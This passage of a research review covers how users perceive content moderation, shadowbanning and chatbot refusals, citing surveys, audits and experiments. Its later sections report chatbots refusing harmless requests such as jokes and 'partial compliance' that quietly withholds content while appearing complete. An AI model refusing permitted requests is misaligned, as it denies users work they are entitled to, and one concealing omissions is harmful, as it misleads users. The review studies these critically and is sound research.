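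West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and examined their folk theories and their attempts to get decisions reversed. West described three common reactions in an interview with Rekdal for *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* Some users thought the platform was suppressing their point of view, some blamed other users who had organized to report them, and some had no theory and wanted to know what to change. West also co-wrote the analysis of the 380 accounts, and both studies cover the period around the 2016 US election, so they aren't entirely independent evidence.

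Users also had a broader idea of moderation than the researchers did. West had in mind removed posts and suspended accounts, but some users included an unexplained loss of followers or a post that got unusually few likes.

### How users diagnose a shadowban

Users have to infer a shadowban from indirect signs. Nicholas (2022) studied these inferences in a survey of 1,205 US social media users for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. According to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*, 9.2 percent of users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, reports that 39 percent of this group blamed their political views and 29 percent blamed their positions on social issues.

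The figures describe beliefs. The questionnaire, published in CDT (2022), counted people as believing they had been banned whether they said they had "known" without being told by the platform or had only suspected it. The survey also relied on memories of events up to a year old, and it couldn't count people who hadn't noticed a restriction. Going by the Reddit survey, there could be many such people.

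*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites Nicholas's figures on why people believed they had been subject to hidden moderation. The most commonly chosen sign was a drop in engagement, such as fewer likes or comments, which 44 percent selected. Checking from a second account and finding their profile or posts missing was selected by 42 percent. Respondents could select two signs, so the groups may overlap. Rekdal puts the number of respondents who held this belief at 274, which implies a margin of error of about six points, too large to say which sign was more common.

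A drop in engagement is weak evidence because it has so many ordinary causes. A post may be dull, go up at a bad time or compete with big news. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a platform restricts 2 percent of accounts and that 90 percent of those see a sharp drop in a given month. Suppose that 20 percent of unrestricted accounts see a similar drop by chance. The probability that an account with a sharp drop is restricted is then

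(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percent. The sign is common among restricted users, but most people who see it are unrestricted. Chatbot users who take one poor answer as proof of a hidden switch to a weaker model face much the same problem.

Reddit provides a rare check on how often such suspicions are right. Suchow and colleagues counted 94,173 checks by 52,539 users over a decade on r/ShadowBan, a forum where a bot checks whether accounts are shadowbanned. Only 3.4 percent of the checks came from shadowbanned accounts, and the researchers call the rest false suspicions.

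That may be a little harsh, because the bot mainly reports whether a whole account is banned, and Reddit moderators can also silently remove single posts. When Suchow and colleagues surveyed 500 people who had used the forum, 10.6 percent gave a removed post as a reason for their suspicion, and 6.2 percent gave a removed comment. Those people may have been right that someone was hiding their content but wrong about how much of it. Others had mistaken technical glitches for bans.

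Low engagement was the most common sign here too, but only 16 percent of people mentioned it, compared with 44 percent in the CDT survey. One likely reason is that CDT offered a list of signs, while Suchow and colleagues asked people to explain their suspicion in their own words. People who visit r/ShadowBan also differ from CDT's respondents because they are looking for a test and don't yet know whether they have been shadowbanned.

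Checking from a second account is a better test, but it can still miss real restrictions or suggest ones that don't exist. Suzor and colleagues describe the owner of an organic farm shop who had criticized Hillary Clinton and brands that use genetically modified ingredients. The owner viewed their own Twitter feed through the Tor browser, which hides a visitor's location, and saw posts that were missing in a normal browser. They took this as evidence of political or commercial censorship. Suzor and colleagues couldn't verify the claim, but thought Twitter had most likely withheld the posts in certain countries. If so, the owner had found a real restriction but misunderstood the reason for it.

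The test can also give false reassurance. Rekdal notes that a blocked post on Facebook can stay visible to the author's direct connections, so a friend who checks would see nothing wrong. If a platform only ranks a post lower, it will still appear on the author's profile. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* calls shadowbanning difficult to detect, then recommends these same two tests, presumably because users have no better ones.

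People who suspect a shadowban easily find more evidence for it. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* describes how anti-abortion activists treat a sudden fall in engagement as confirmation that shadowbanning is real and ideological. Pro-abortion activists also distrust the platforms. Both sides might be partly right if a platform restricts posts about abortion regardless of viewpoint, but neither can tell this from its own engagement figures. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, calls such beliefs "algorithmic folklore" because people pass them on informally and they can conflict with official accounts. People who have heard many similar stories will probably need less evidence to tell another.

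### Why denials don't settle the matter

Platforms usually deny shadowbanning, but their denials depend on how they define it. Rekdal quotes Twitter's claim that "we don't shadow ban! Ever," though the company also said it ranked posts by "bad-faith actors" lower. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said that Facebook had no shadowbanning policy, but that people who used the term were probably referring to its "demotions." Facebook doesn't tell publishers when it demotes their pages because it worries they would use the details to find workarounds.

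A user whose posts have disappeared from other people's feeds is unlikely to care about this distinction. Grüning and Katsaros note that platforms typically reduce the visibility of borderline posts without telling the author or viewers. Thakur calls the companies' definitions misleadingly narrow and reports that users who believed shadowbanning was happening often felt "gaslit" by public denials. Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, describes a similar idea, "black box gaslighting," in which platforms may use their perceived authority over their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know.

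Outside measurements have contradicted at least one official explanation, Twitter's 2018 claim that bugs caused some visibility problems. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles with essentially an automated version of the second-account check. Their program looked for accounts that were missing from search suggestions or search results, or whose posts Twitter had replaced with a notice that they were unavailable. The restrictions it found were real, though it could miss other kinds.

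Restrictions affected 2.34 percent of profiles in the networks around randomly chosen users, and 0.50 percent in those around French members of parliament. Restricted accounts also tended to be connected to each other. In the random sample, about 17 percent of a restricted account's contacts were restricted too, compared with 2 percent for an unrestricted account. Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that a bug affecting users at random is statistically unlikely. They don't rule out a bug that affects similar accounts, and an ordinary spam filter might produce the same clusters.

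In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for shadowbans several times in 2020 and 2021. Shadowbans were fairly rare and more likely to affect accounts that behaved like bots. This supports the belief that Twitter was hiding some accounts, but not that it was doing so for political reasons.

Some theories about hidden moderation sound paranoid but turn out to be true. In 2020 The Intercept obtained internal TikTok documents with instructions for moderators to suppress posts by people they considered too ugly, poor or disabled. As Rekdal recounts, TikTok said the policies were meant to prevent bullying and were no longer in use, but the reason stated in the documents was to keep new users and grow the app. A TikTok creator who had guessed this in 2019 couldn't have proved it with view counts, and a denial from the company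 would have been weak evidence against it.

### Belief and measurement on TikTok

Ibrahim and Girmay directly tested the popular belief that TikTok suppresses one side of political arguments. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. In April 2026 they recorded the public counters on 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

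When Ibrahim and Girmay pooled the hourly observations for Israel and Palestine, TikTok appeared to be suppressing the pro-Palestinian side, and the probability of getting such a large gap by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁶. But the hourly counts for one video are nearly identical, so treating each as new evidence is like interviewing the same person a hundred times and reporting a hundred respondents. To show how misleading this is, they repeatedly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removed any real effect of politics. The pooled test still showed a significant gap 95 percent of the time.

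They then summarized each account by its typical peak reach and compared the two sides using Cliff's δ. This measure pairs every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first side's account has more reach minus the share in which the second side's does. A value of 0 means the two shares are equal, and 1 means the first side's account has more reach in every pair.

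| | Reach: δ (95% interval) | Engagement per view: δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump versus anti-Trump | 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.49) | −0.51 (−0.82 to −0.15) |
| Pro-Israel versus pro-Palestinian | 0.06 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.26) |

The gap in reach almost disappeared. Too few accounts posted about immigration enforcement to support a conclusion. Part of the original gap came from differences between the accounts. The median pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times larger, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic.

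Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay suggest that a more engaged audience better explains what people take for a shadowban. This might account for some of the suspicion, since creators whose followers react strongly may expect more views than they get. But the audit didn't measure what creators believed.

Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression, which may overstate how much they can rule out. A δ of 0.49 would mean that the pro-Trump account had more reach in about three out of four pairs. A creator would surely care about a disadvantage of that size, and the audit can only just exclude it.

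Because the audit compares two sides of an argument, it would also miss any penalty that TikTok applied equally to both. It can't show whether TikTok has restricted a particular creator's account, because view counts depend on the audience's behavior as well as the platform's. The researchers found accounts by searching Google for prominent voices on each topic, so creators whom TikTok had already hidden from most users would have been less likely to be included.

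## Laboratory experiments: trust in human, automated and unnamed moderators

Many people whose posts are removed blame an algorithm. Surveys can't easily show whether this belief makes the removal seem worse, because algorithms and humans tend to remove different posts. In an experiment, researchers can show everyone the same removal and randomly vary only who is said to have moderated it or how the notice is worded.

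A drawback of these experiments is that participants usually see a stranger's post deleted. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Common sense or censorship* that prompting people to write hate speech in order to delete it would raise ethical problems. Most of the ratings therefore come from bystanders, who have neither had a post deleted nor been accused of anything.

### Who made the decision

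Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible*, ran a two-day experiment on a simulated social network. They preregistered their plan before collecting data. According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people thought they were testing a new site for sharing pictures of food, and the other "users" were bots. Each participant saw that a moderator had acted on one bot's harassing comment to another. The comment was either clearly abusive or ambiguous, and the site attributed the decision to an AI, to other users or to nobody.

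Participants trusted the decision less when it came from an AI than from other users. They also saw the system as less accountable, meaning less likely to act in the interest of all users. Ozanne and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI's disadvantage was greatest for ambiguous comments. Newswise reports that it appeared only for those comments, and that trust was about equal when the harassment was clear. Either way, people seem to doubt an AI mainly when they aren't sure what the right decision is.

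The type of moderator made no detectable difference to how fair or objective people found the process, or to how well they thought they understood it. These null results are only weak evidence that the type of moderator doesn't matter. With fewer than 400 people split among three types, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation.

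Ozanne told Newswise that in doubtful cases people also questioned the AI more than an unknown moderator. That gives platforms a reason not to mention automation, at least until users find out. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post*, a related experiment by Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, found that participants were less likely to report a later harassing comment if the site had identified who moderated an earlier one. The researchers suspect that participants thought their help wasn't needed.

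Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, found that people on average trusted an AI moderator as much as a human one. They showed 676 people posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts, along with a decision to flag the post or leave it alone. The decision came from an AI, a human or both. Some participants got no explanation, some got one, and others could suggest changes to the system, which the researchers call interactive transparency.

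That average includes people who disagreed about what machines are good at. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that people trusted the AI more if they thought of machines as accurate and objective, and less if they thought machines couldn't make subjective judgments. None of the 18 versions of the experiment manipulated these beliefs, so people who already liked AI may simply have rated it higher. Penn State also reports that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation in another study by the same two researchers.

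*Human vs. Machine*, a summary by the moderation company Unitary, reports that people trusted a moderation system more when an AI and a human made the decision together.

Participants who could add their own terms to the AI's list of suspicious words trusted the AI as much as a human editor. Molina and Sundar attribute this to a greater sense of agency, which fits the "voice" criterion in procedural justice theory. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report inappropriate posts. Similarly, people felt they had more of a voice if the form included a text box for their objections. But a text box could have this effect even if nobody reads the responses, and neither result shows that user input led to better decisions.

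### Reasons, and links to the rules

Gonçalves and colleagues varied the notice as well as the moderator. In April 2020 they showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a blurred copy and a removal notice. The moderator was either an employee with an ordinary name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice said only that the post had broken the rules, or linked to the community guidelines, or named the specific problem. (Facebook funded the study with an unrestricted gift.)

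Human and algorithmic moderators didn't differ significantly on fairness, legitimacy or trust. The one clear difference was in transparency, where the algorithm scored higher if the notice gave no reason. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, adjusted for people's attitudes toward immigrants and agreement with the post:

| Notice | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Says only that the post broke the rules | 4.90 | 4.66 |
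| Links to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Names the specific problem | 5.26 | 5.33 |

The algorithm's advantage was no larger for hate speech than for profanity. It should have been larger if participants had inferred part of the reason for the removal from the name ModerHate.

Telling participants what was wrong with the post made the process seem more transparent, but not fairer. In the Reddit survey, by contrast, people who had received an explanation rated the removal of their own post as considerably fairer. One likely reason is that participants in the experiment had just read the offending post, so being told that it contained hate speech gave them little new information. People whose own posts are removed often don't know why.

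In their abstract, Gonçalves and colleagues warn that sending users to the guidelines reduces trust and perceived fairness. The regression table supports a narrower claim. Compared with a notice that gave no reason, the link lowered the perceived fairness of an algorithm's decision by 0.28 points. To get the effect for a human moderator, one adds the interaction term:

−0.28 + 0.29 = 0.01

The link did essentially no harm when it came from a human. Trust followed a similar pattern when the post contained profanity, with estimates of −0.26 for the algorithm and −0.07 for the human. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect algorithms to give personalized answers and feel let down by a generic page.

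Users sometimes welcome guidelines. Shim and Jhaver found that showing guidelines on the reporting form made the process seem more transparent. People need the rules to decide what to report, but when they read a removal notice, they want to know which rule applied.

All of these effects are small compared with the effect of the post's content. In the baseline condition, where an algorithm removed the post and no reason was given, participants rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points fairer than the removal of profanity. The remaining participants were unusually attentive, because Gonçalves and colleagues excluded 1,733 of the 4,603 people who took the survey, about half of them for failing an attention check. Ordinary users who skim a notice may react less to its wording.

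### Deleting abuse or answering it in public

Some bystanders belong to the group that the abuse targets, but the experiments so far treat bystanders as one group. Sasse and Grossklags (2023), in *Breaking the Silence*, asked 839 German speakers to imagine joining a Facebook group for their town. Two posts by women had drawn sexist replies, one of them a crude chat-up line to a student looking for a room. The moderators either deleted the replies and posted a note saying so, or left them up. They also either reprimanded the author publicly, mentioned that they had contacted him privately, or said nothing more.

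Deletion made people feel safer and more willing to take part. When the sexist replies stayed up, a public reprimand raised feelings of safety by 0.83 standard deviations compared with no response, and a private one raised them by 0.53. Deletion with a public reprimand did somewhat better than the reprimand alone.

By contrast, both men and women thought a reprimand was fairer when they could still see the comment it referred to, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. Sasse and Grossklags suggest that people want to judge the offense for themselves. But visibility alone didn't make moderation seem fair, since participants gave the lowest fairness ratings when the sexist replies were left up without any response.

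When the replies stayed up, women felt less safe than men (2.08 against 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 5). When the moderators deleted them, women were more willing than men to take part (2.86 against 2.52). Adding a public reprimand to a deletion increased men's trust in the moderators but made no difference to women's. This might mean that women needed less persuading that the deletion was justified.

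Women felt safest with deletion but also thought it less fair, so the conflict between hiding abuse and showing it exists within individuals as well as between targets and onlookers. The women were also reading about insults to fictional strangers, and someone who had received the insult might care much less about whether others could inspect it.

A notice that hides abuse can still remind people of it. Participants thought sexism was more common in the group when moderators deleted the sexist replies and publicly reprimanded the people who posted them than when moderators deleted the replies without comment. The University of Michigan's *Moderating online content increases accountability, can harm some platform users* describes a similar problem on Reddit and the live-streaming site Twitch, where visible moderation made people more accountable but could also draw attention to offensive content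 and further harm marginalized users.

### Chatbots that talk to offenders

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations given through conversation, with people who had just had a toxic comment removed from one of seven large Reddit communities. It was a field experiment with unpaid volunteers and real comments, so it avoids the main weakness of the laboratory studies. Of roughly 7,400 people invited between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a control group or chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT models.

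In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the comment, then tried to show them what was wrong with it. Some versions told stories or cited the community's norms. Many participants defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending. "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" one asked. For the second wave, Foote and colleagues made the chatbot more casual and had it begin with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

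| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The second approach looks much better, but only the first invitation mentioned the removed comment, so the two waves may have attracted different people.

Neither approach measurably changed behavior. In the four weeks after the removal, people who talked to a chatbot were about as toxic and as active as the control group, and about as likely to have another comment removed. Even those who reflected on their behavior, some of whom promised to do better, didn't improve noticeably more than those who didn't reflect. Foote and colleagues suggest that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Another explanation is that the people who had good conversations were rarely toxic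 to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

The control group had also lost a comment and agreed to talk, so the experiment measures only what the conversation added and doesn't rule out an effect from the removal itself. But it is a reason not to judge an intervention by people's immediate response.

### Why bots do better on Reddit

The laboratory results seem to conflict with the Reddit data, in which users complied more after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. Much of the conflict comes from how Zhou and colleagues measure compliance. The bots' advantage in their score comes almost entirely from users who kept posting, which doesn't require trust. A user who thinks a bot is stupid may ignore its message and post again the next day.

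Bots also get the easier cases. Only 0.5 percent of their messages on Reddit concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7 percent of those from moderator-team accounts and 4 percent of those from moderators' personal accounts. In the experiment by Ozanne and colleagues, the AI did about as well as other users only in clear cases. But easier cases can't be the whole explanation, because the bots' advantage on Reddit was largest for harmful content, where one would expect more ambiguity.

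Another difference is whether participants wrote the moderated post or only saw it. A human moderator may seem better at understanding context to a bystander, but the person who wrote the post sees someone who has read it and disapproved. Zhou and colleagues think this gives bots an "impersonality advantage", which experiments on bystanders can't test. The complaints about condescension suggest that this advantage has limits, because people felt judged by the chatbots in Foote and colleagues' study even though they were openly bots. If impersonality helps, it may depend more on a short, standard message than on the sender being a machine.

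The studies also differ in what they mean by "human". Ozanne and colleagues compared the AI with other users, Gonçalves and colleagues with a platform employee, and Zhou and colleagues with volunteers who may know the community well. People seem to distinguish between these kinds of moderator. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024), 200 Americans rated invented cases, including permanent bans for posts about terrorism. They saw punishment as more necessary for justice on Twitter, where the company moderates, than on Reddit, where volunteers do (4.48 against 3.93 on a five-point scale).

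## Laboratory experiments: how people rate chatbot refusals

In most moderation experiments, participants see a stranger's post removed. Chatbot experiments are closer to real use because researchers can show participants a refusal of a request presented as their own. But the researchers usually write the request, and participants rate the reply without being able to respond to it.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early controlled comparison of refusal styles. In the baseline style, the chatbot said only that it couldn't help. In the factual style it added a reason, in the diverting style it moved on to a related topic it could discuss, and in the opinionated style it stressed that the request was inappropriate. One study covered requests the chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and another covered requests its policies ruled out.

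Participants found the baseline refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. This fits Schumpe and Leander's argument that people resist a restriction less when someone offers them another way to reach their goal, though frustration is not the same as resistance.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues added a type of reply in which the chatbot refuses without saying so. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who used four simulated chatbots and asked each one two prepared questions. Every question came with a motive. For example, the motive for asking how to start a fire without matches was either to prepare for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

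Some participants saw the chatbots fully answer the benign requests but not the malicious ones, and the others saw the reverse. Either way, each participant saw four full answers and one example each of a direct refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection to a related topic, and partial compliance. Of the 3,840 ratings, 1,920 were for full answers and 480 were for each of the alternatives.

The table shows the average rating for full answers on a seven-point scale, and how far the other replies fell below or rose above it:

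| Rating | Full answer | Partial compliance | Explained refusal | Redirection | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −1.42 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −3.68 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −1.41 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −3.45 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −0.62 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −2.36 |
| Likelihood of future use | 5.49 | −1.21 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −2.98 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −0.94 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −2.63 |
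| Frustration | 2.30 | +1.11 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +2.85 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +0.26 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +1.58 |

Participants rated partial compliance much better than any open refusal. A direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11, or 61 percent less. The difference in disturbance was even larger. Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half.

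Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating by 1.53 points, but its satisfaction rating by only 0.77. Similarly, explanations in the Reddit survey improved perceived fairness much more than people's willingness to post again. A reason seems to help people accept how a decision was made, but it doesn't give them what they asked for.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the advantage of partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues wanted requests that looked neutral when no motive was given, so participants asked things like "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A general answer to either question is nearly complete. In the fireworks example, the user wants specific figures, so a general answer would be far less useful. Openly refusing to explain how vaccines work also seems absurd, so refusals of riskier requests might get better ratings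 than these did.

### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues report that the assigned motive had a negligible effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was 0.023 for helpfulness and at most 0.001 for everything else. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, with an effect size of 0.733. That isn't very informative, because each participant rated both the match and their satisfaction for the same reply at the same time.

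They also report that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a benign one, but the regression behind this claim can't support it. Each combination of reply and motive occurred in only one of the two groups, so the experiment produced ten averages, and the model fits eleven coefficients to them. Many sets of coefficients would fit equally well, so the individual values mean little.

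Adding up the coefficients still recovers the averages. For satisfaction with a direct refusal, relative to a full answer to a benign request, the sums are

benign motive: −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94

malicious motive: −3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28

The same calculation for the other replies gives these approximate averages:

| Reply | Satisfaction, benign | Satisfaction, malicious | Appropriateness, benign | Appropriateness, malicious |
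|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

People with a malicious motive were more satisfied with open refusals than people with a benign motive, and they rated direct refusals about one point more appropriate. But they were slightly less satisfied with full answers. These opposing effects nearly cancel out, which helps explain why motive seems not to matter on average.

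The type of reply still mattered much more than the motive. Participants playing someone who planned harm rated their satisfaction with full answers at 5.4 and with direct refusals at 2.4. But the table suggests that people distinguish between deserved and undeserved refusals, at least when they are playing a role.

### What partial compliance hides

Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an "illusion of compliance," and compare it to the tactful vagueness people use to avoid embarrassing each other.

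Participants noticed that partial answers left something out. They rated the chatbot's compliance with the request 1.34 points lower for partial compliance than for a full answer, and 4.18 points lower for a direct refusal. But the ratings don't show whether participants thought the chatbot was withholding information or didn't have it.

The transparency ratings suggest that many participants didn't suspect anything. Partial compliance averaged 4.41 and explained refusals 4.25, so replies that concealed their omissions seemed at least as open as refusals that stated their reasons. The gap is small and could be due to chance, but an honest explanation should have scored much higher. These ratings measure how transparent a reply appears, which is a poor guide to how transparent it is when the reply is designed to hide something.

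The experiment also didn't measure how people's ratings would change if they learned that the vagueness was deliberate. Procedural justice theory predicts they would feel unfairly treated, and public anger at weakened answers in commercial chatbots suggests the same. Partial compliance might keep most of its advantage if users rarely find out, but it might not if they compare answers from several chatbots or share examples online.

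None of the five replies both gave a general answer and said that it had left something out. Redirection comes closest, but it declines the request and offers different information. Comparing it with a general answer that doesn't mention the omission therefore can't separate the effect of admitting a restriction from the effect of giving less relevant content. A better test would show everyone the same general answer and show half the participants an added sentence such as "I've left out the specific settings because they could enable harm." If the added sentence barely changed ratings, companies would have little reason to keep the omission secret.

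Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they rarely used partial compliance for requests with a malicious motive. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last among the refusal strategies. Zheng and colleagues see this as a mismatch with what users want. But a system that learned only from these user ratings would also learn to give full answers to malicious requests, so user preference alone isn't a good reason to adopt a strategy.

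### Hiding false information

An experiment with 148 IBM employees seems to make a stronger case for hiding content. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked them to imagine they were journalists writing short biographies with help from an AI system. On average, 43 percent of the factual claims in the system's answers were false. Some participants saw the original answers, and others saw versions with either the false or the true claims highlighted. Two more versions replaced the false claims, either with the mark "[..]" or with vaguer statements that were true. For instance, "Paris in 1950" might become "another country in the 1950s."

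Both ways of hiding false claims increased trust, measured on a five-point scale covering the system's ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust averaged 3.87 for each, compared with 3.22 for the original answers and 3.23 for answers with the false claims highlighted. People's desire to use the system didn't differ significantly between versions. Do and Geyer suggest that a short session can change what people think of a system without making them want to use it.

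The extra trust was largely deserved, because the hidden claims were wrong. Participants correctly judged whether a statement about the person was true 90 percent of the time with the vague version, 86 percent with the removals, and 66 percent when the false claims were highlighted. By contrast, a safety intervention usually hides information because it is accurate enough to be dangerous. This makes the answer less useful to the person who asked, so there is no similar reason for their trust to increase.

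The experiment also relied on human labels to identify false claims. A real system would sometimes hide true claims by mistake, and users who couldn't see that anything had been hidden would have no reason to check. Do and Geyer add that participants knew almost nothing about the subjects of the biographies, and might have rated the answers lower if they had realized something important was missing.

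The "[..]" mark shows that text was removed but doesn't explain the removal. Participants trusted the marked version as much as the unmarked vague version, so the experiment found no sign that disclosing the omission reduced trust. But with about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a modest difference. In earlier interviews about the design, most of the six participants preferred the mark to an unmarked removal, partly because they wanted to know that text was missing.

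### When refusals become frequent

Users may appreciate the reason given for a chatbot's first refusal but find a fourth explained refusal irritating. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions and answers in one of five conditions: the chatbot never refused, or it refused two or four times, either with or without a reason. Half of the other answers were correct and half were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false.

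All these refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than safety. The chatbot said it was unable to answer and, in the explained conditions, added that it hadn't found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. The following are average satisfaction ratings for the refusals on a five-point scale:

| Refusals in 18 exchanges | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
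| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was much smaller and not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer.

Repetition could also account for this result. The chatbot gave only two different reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice. A stock phrase may lose its effect once people recognize it, and a chatbot that gave a specific reason each time might do better. When refusals came without a reason, their frequency made no difference to ratings, but those ratings were already so close to the minimum of 1 that they could hardly have fallen further.

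Participants were less satisfied with even the best-rated refusals than with hallucinations, although they could tell that the hallucinations were less accurate than correct answers. People may prefer a bad answer to none, which is a problem for any company that judges its safety interventions by user satisfaction.

Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that refusing some questions makes a chatbot's other answers seem more reliable. When a chatbot admits that it can't answer a question, users could infer that it has checked the answers it does give. But participants rated the other answers as equally accurate, and the chatbot as equally confident in them, whether it refused or not.

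Refusals didn't significantly change the overall rating of the system either, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use the system. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the chatbots that did. For everyone else, a few unsatisfying exchanges apparently weren't enough to change their opinion. Refusals may also have mattered little compared with the hallucinations, since every chatbot was wrong in half of the answers it gave.

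It is unclear whether these results apply to safety refusals. "I found conflicting information" implies nothing about the person asking, while "this could enable harm" suggests that they might be dangerous. Users could therefore resent four safety refusals more than four admissions of ignorance. But someone who agrees with the safety rule might accept every refusal.

### Votes on real requests

Some evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that people do react worse to safety refusals. On this website, people enter a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. These are field data rather than a laboratory experiment, so the requests are real, but nobody randomly assigned the refusals.

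Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest with about 88 percent accuracy. The labels included ethical refusals, which cited safety, law or morality, or turned down an improper request without giving a reason. Technical refusals cited a limitation such as a lack of current data. Disclaimers mentioned a concern or limitation but still tried to answer.

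| Type of answer | Won the vote | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models and the features of both answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning the comparison by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem paternalistic because they involve a judgment about the user's intentions, while technical refusals only indicate a limitation.

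The difference may also depend on what the other model wrote. If someone asks for the current price of gold and neither model can look it up, voters compare a refusal with an invented number. If someone asks for a crude joke, the other model probably provides one. Even voters who don't feel judged could therefore penalize ethical refusals more, because the other model gave them what they wanted.

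Pasch found that an increase of one standard deviation in the length of ethical refusals raised their win rate by 9 percentage points, and takes this as support for giving context, reasons or alternatives. But the same increase raised the win rate by about 8 points across all answers. People on Chatbot Arena seem to prefer longer text in general, so the result for refusals is weak evidence that they value an explanation.

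About 70 percent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag as harmful, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7 percent of votes, compared with 11 percent for refusals of flagged prompts. Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. This is plausible and fits the appropriateness ratings in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. However, the raw win rates don't account for how the other model responded. It is probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal has a better chance of winning against another refusal than against an answer.

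The disclaimer results hint at how users react when a chatbot is open about a restriction. In the adjusted comparison, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by only 7 points. But many of these answers left nothing out. In one of Pasch's examples, the answer includes a statement that the model doesn't encourage gambling, followed by the betting formulas the user wanted. The result shows that people tolerate a warning, which is easier to accept than an answer with information missing.

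### How the wording has changed

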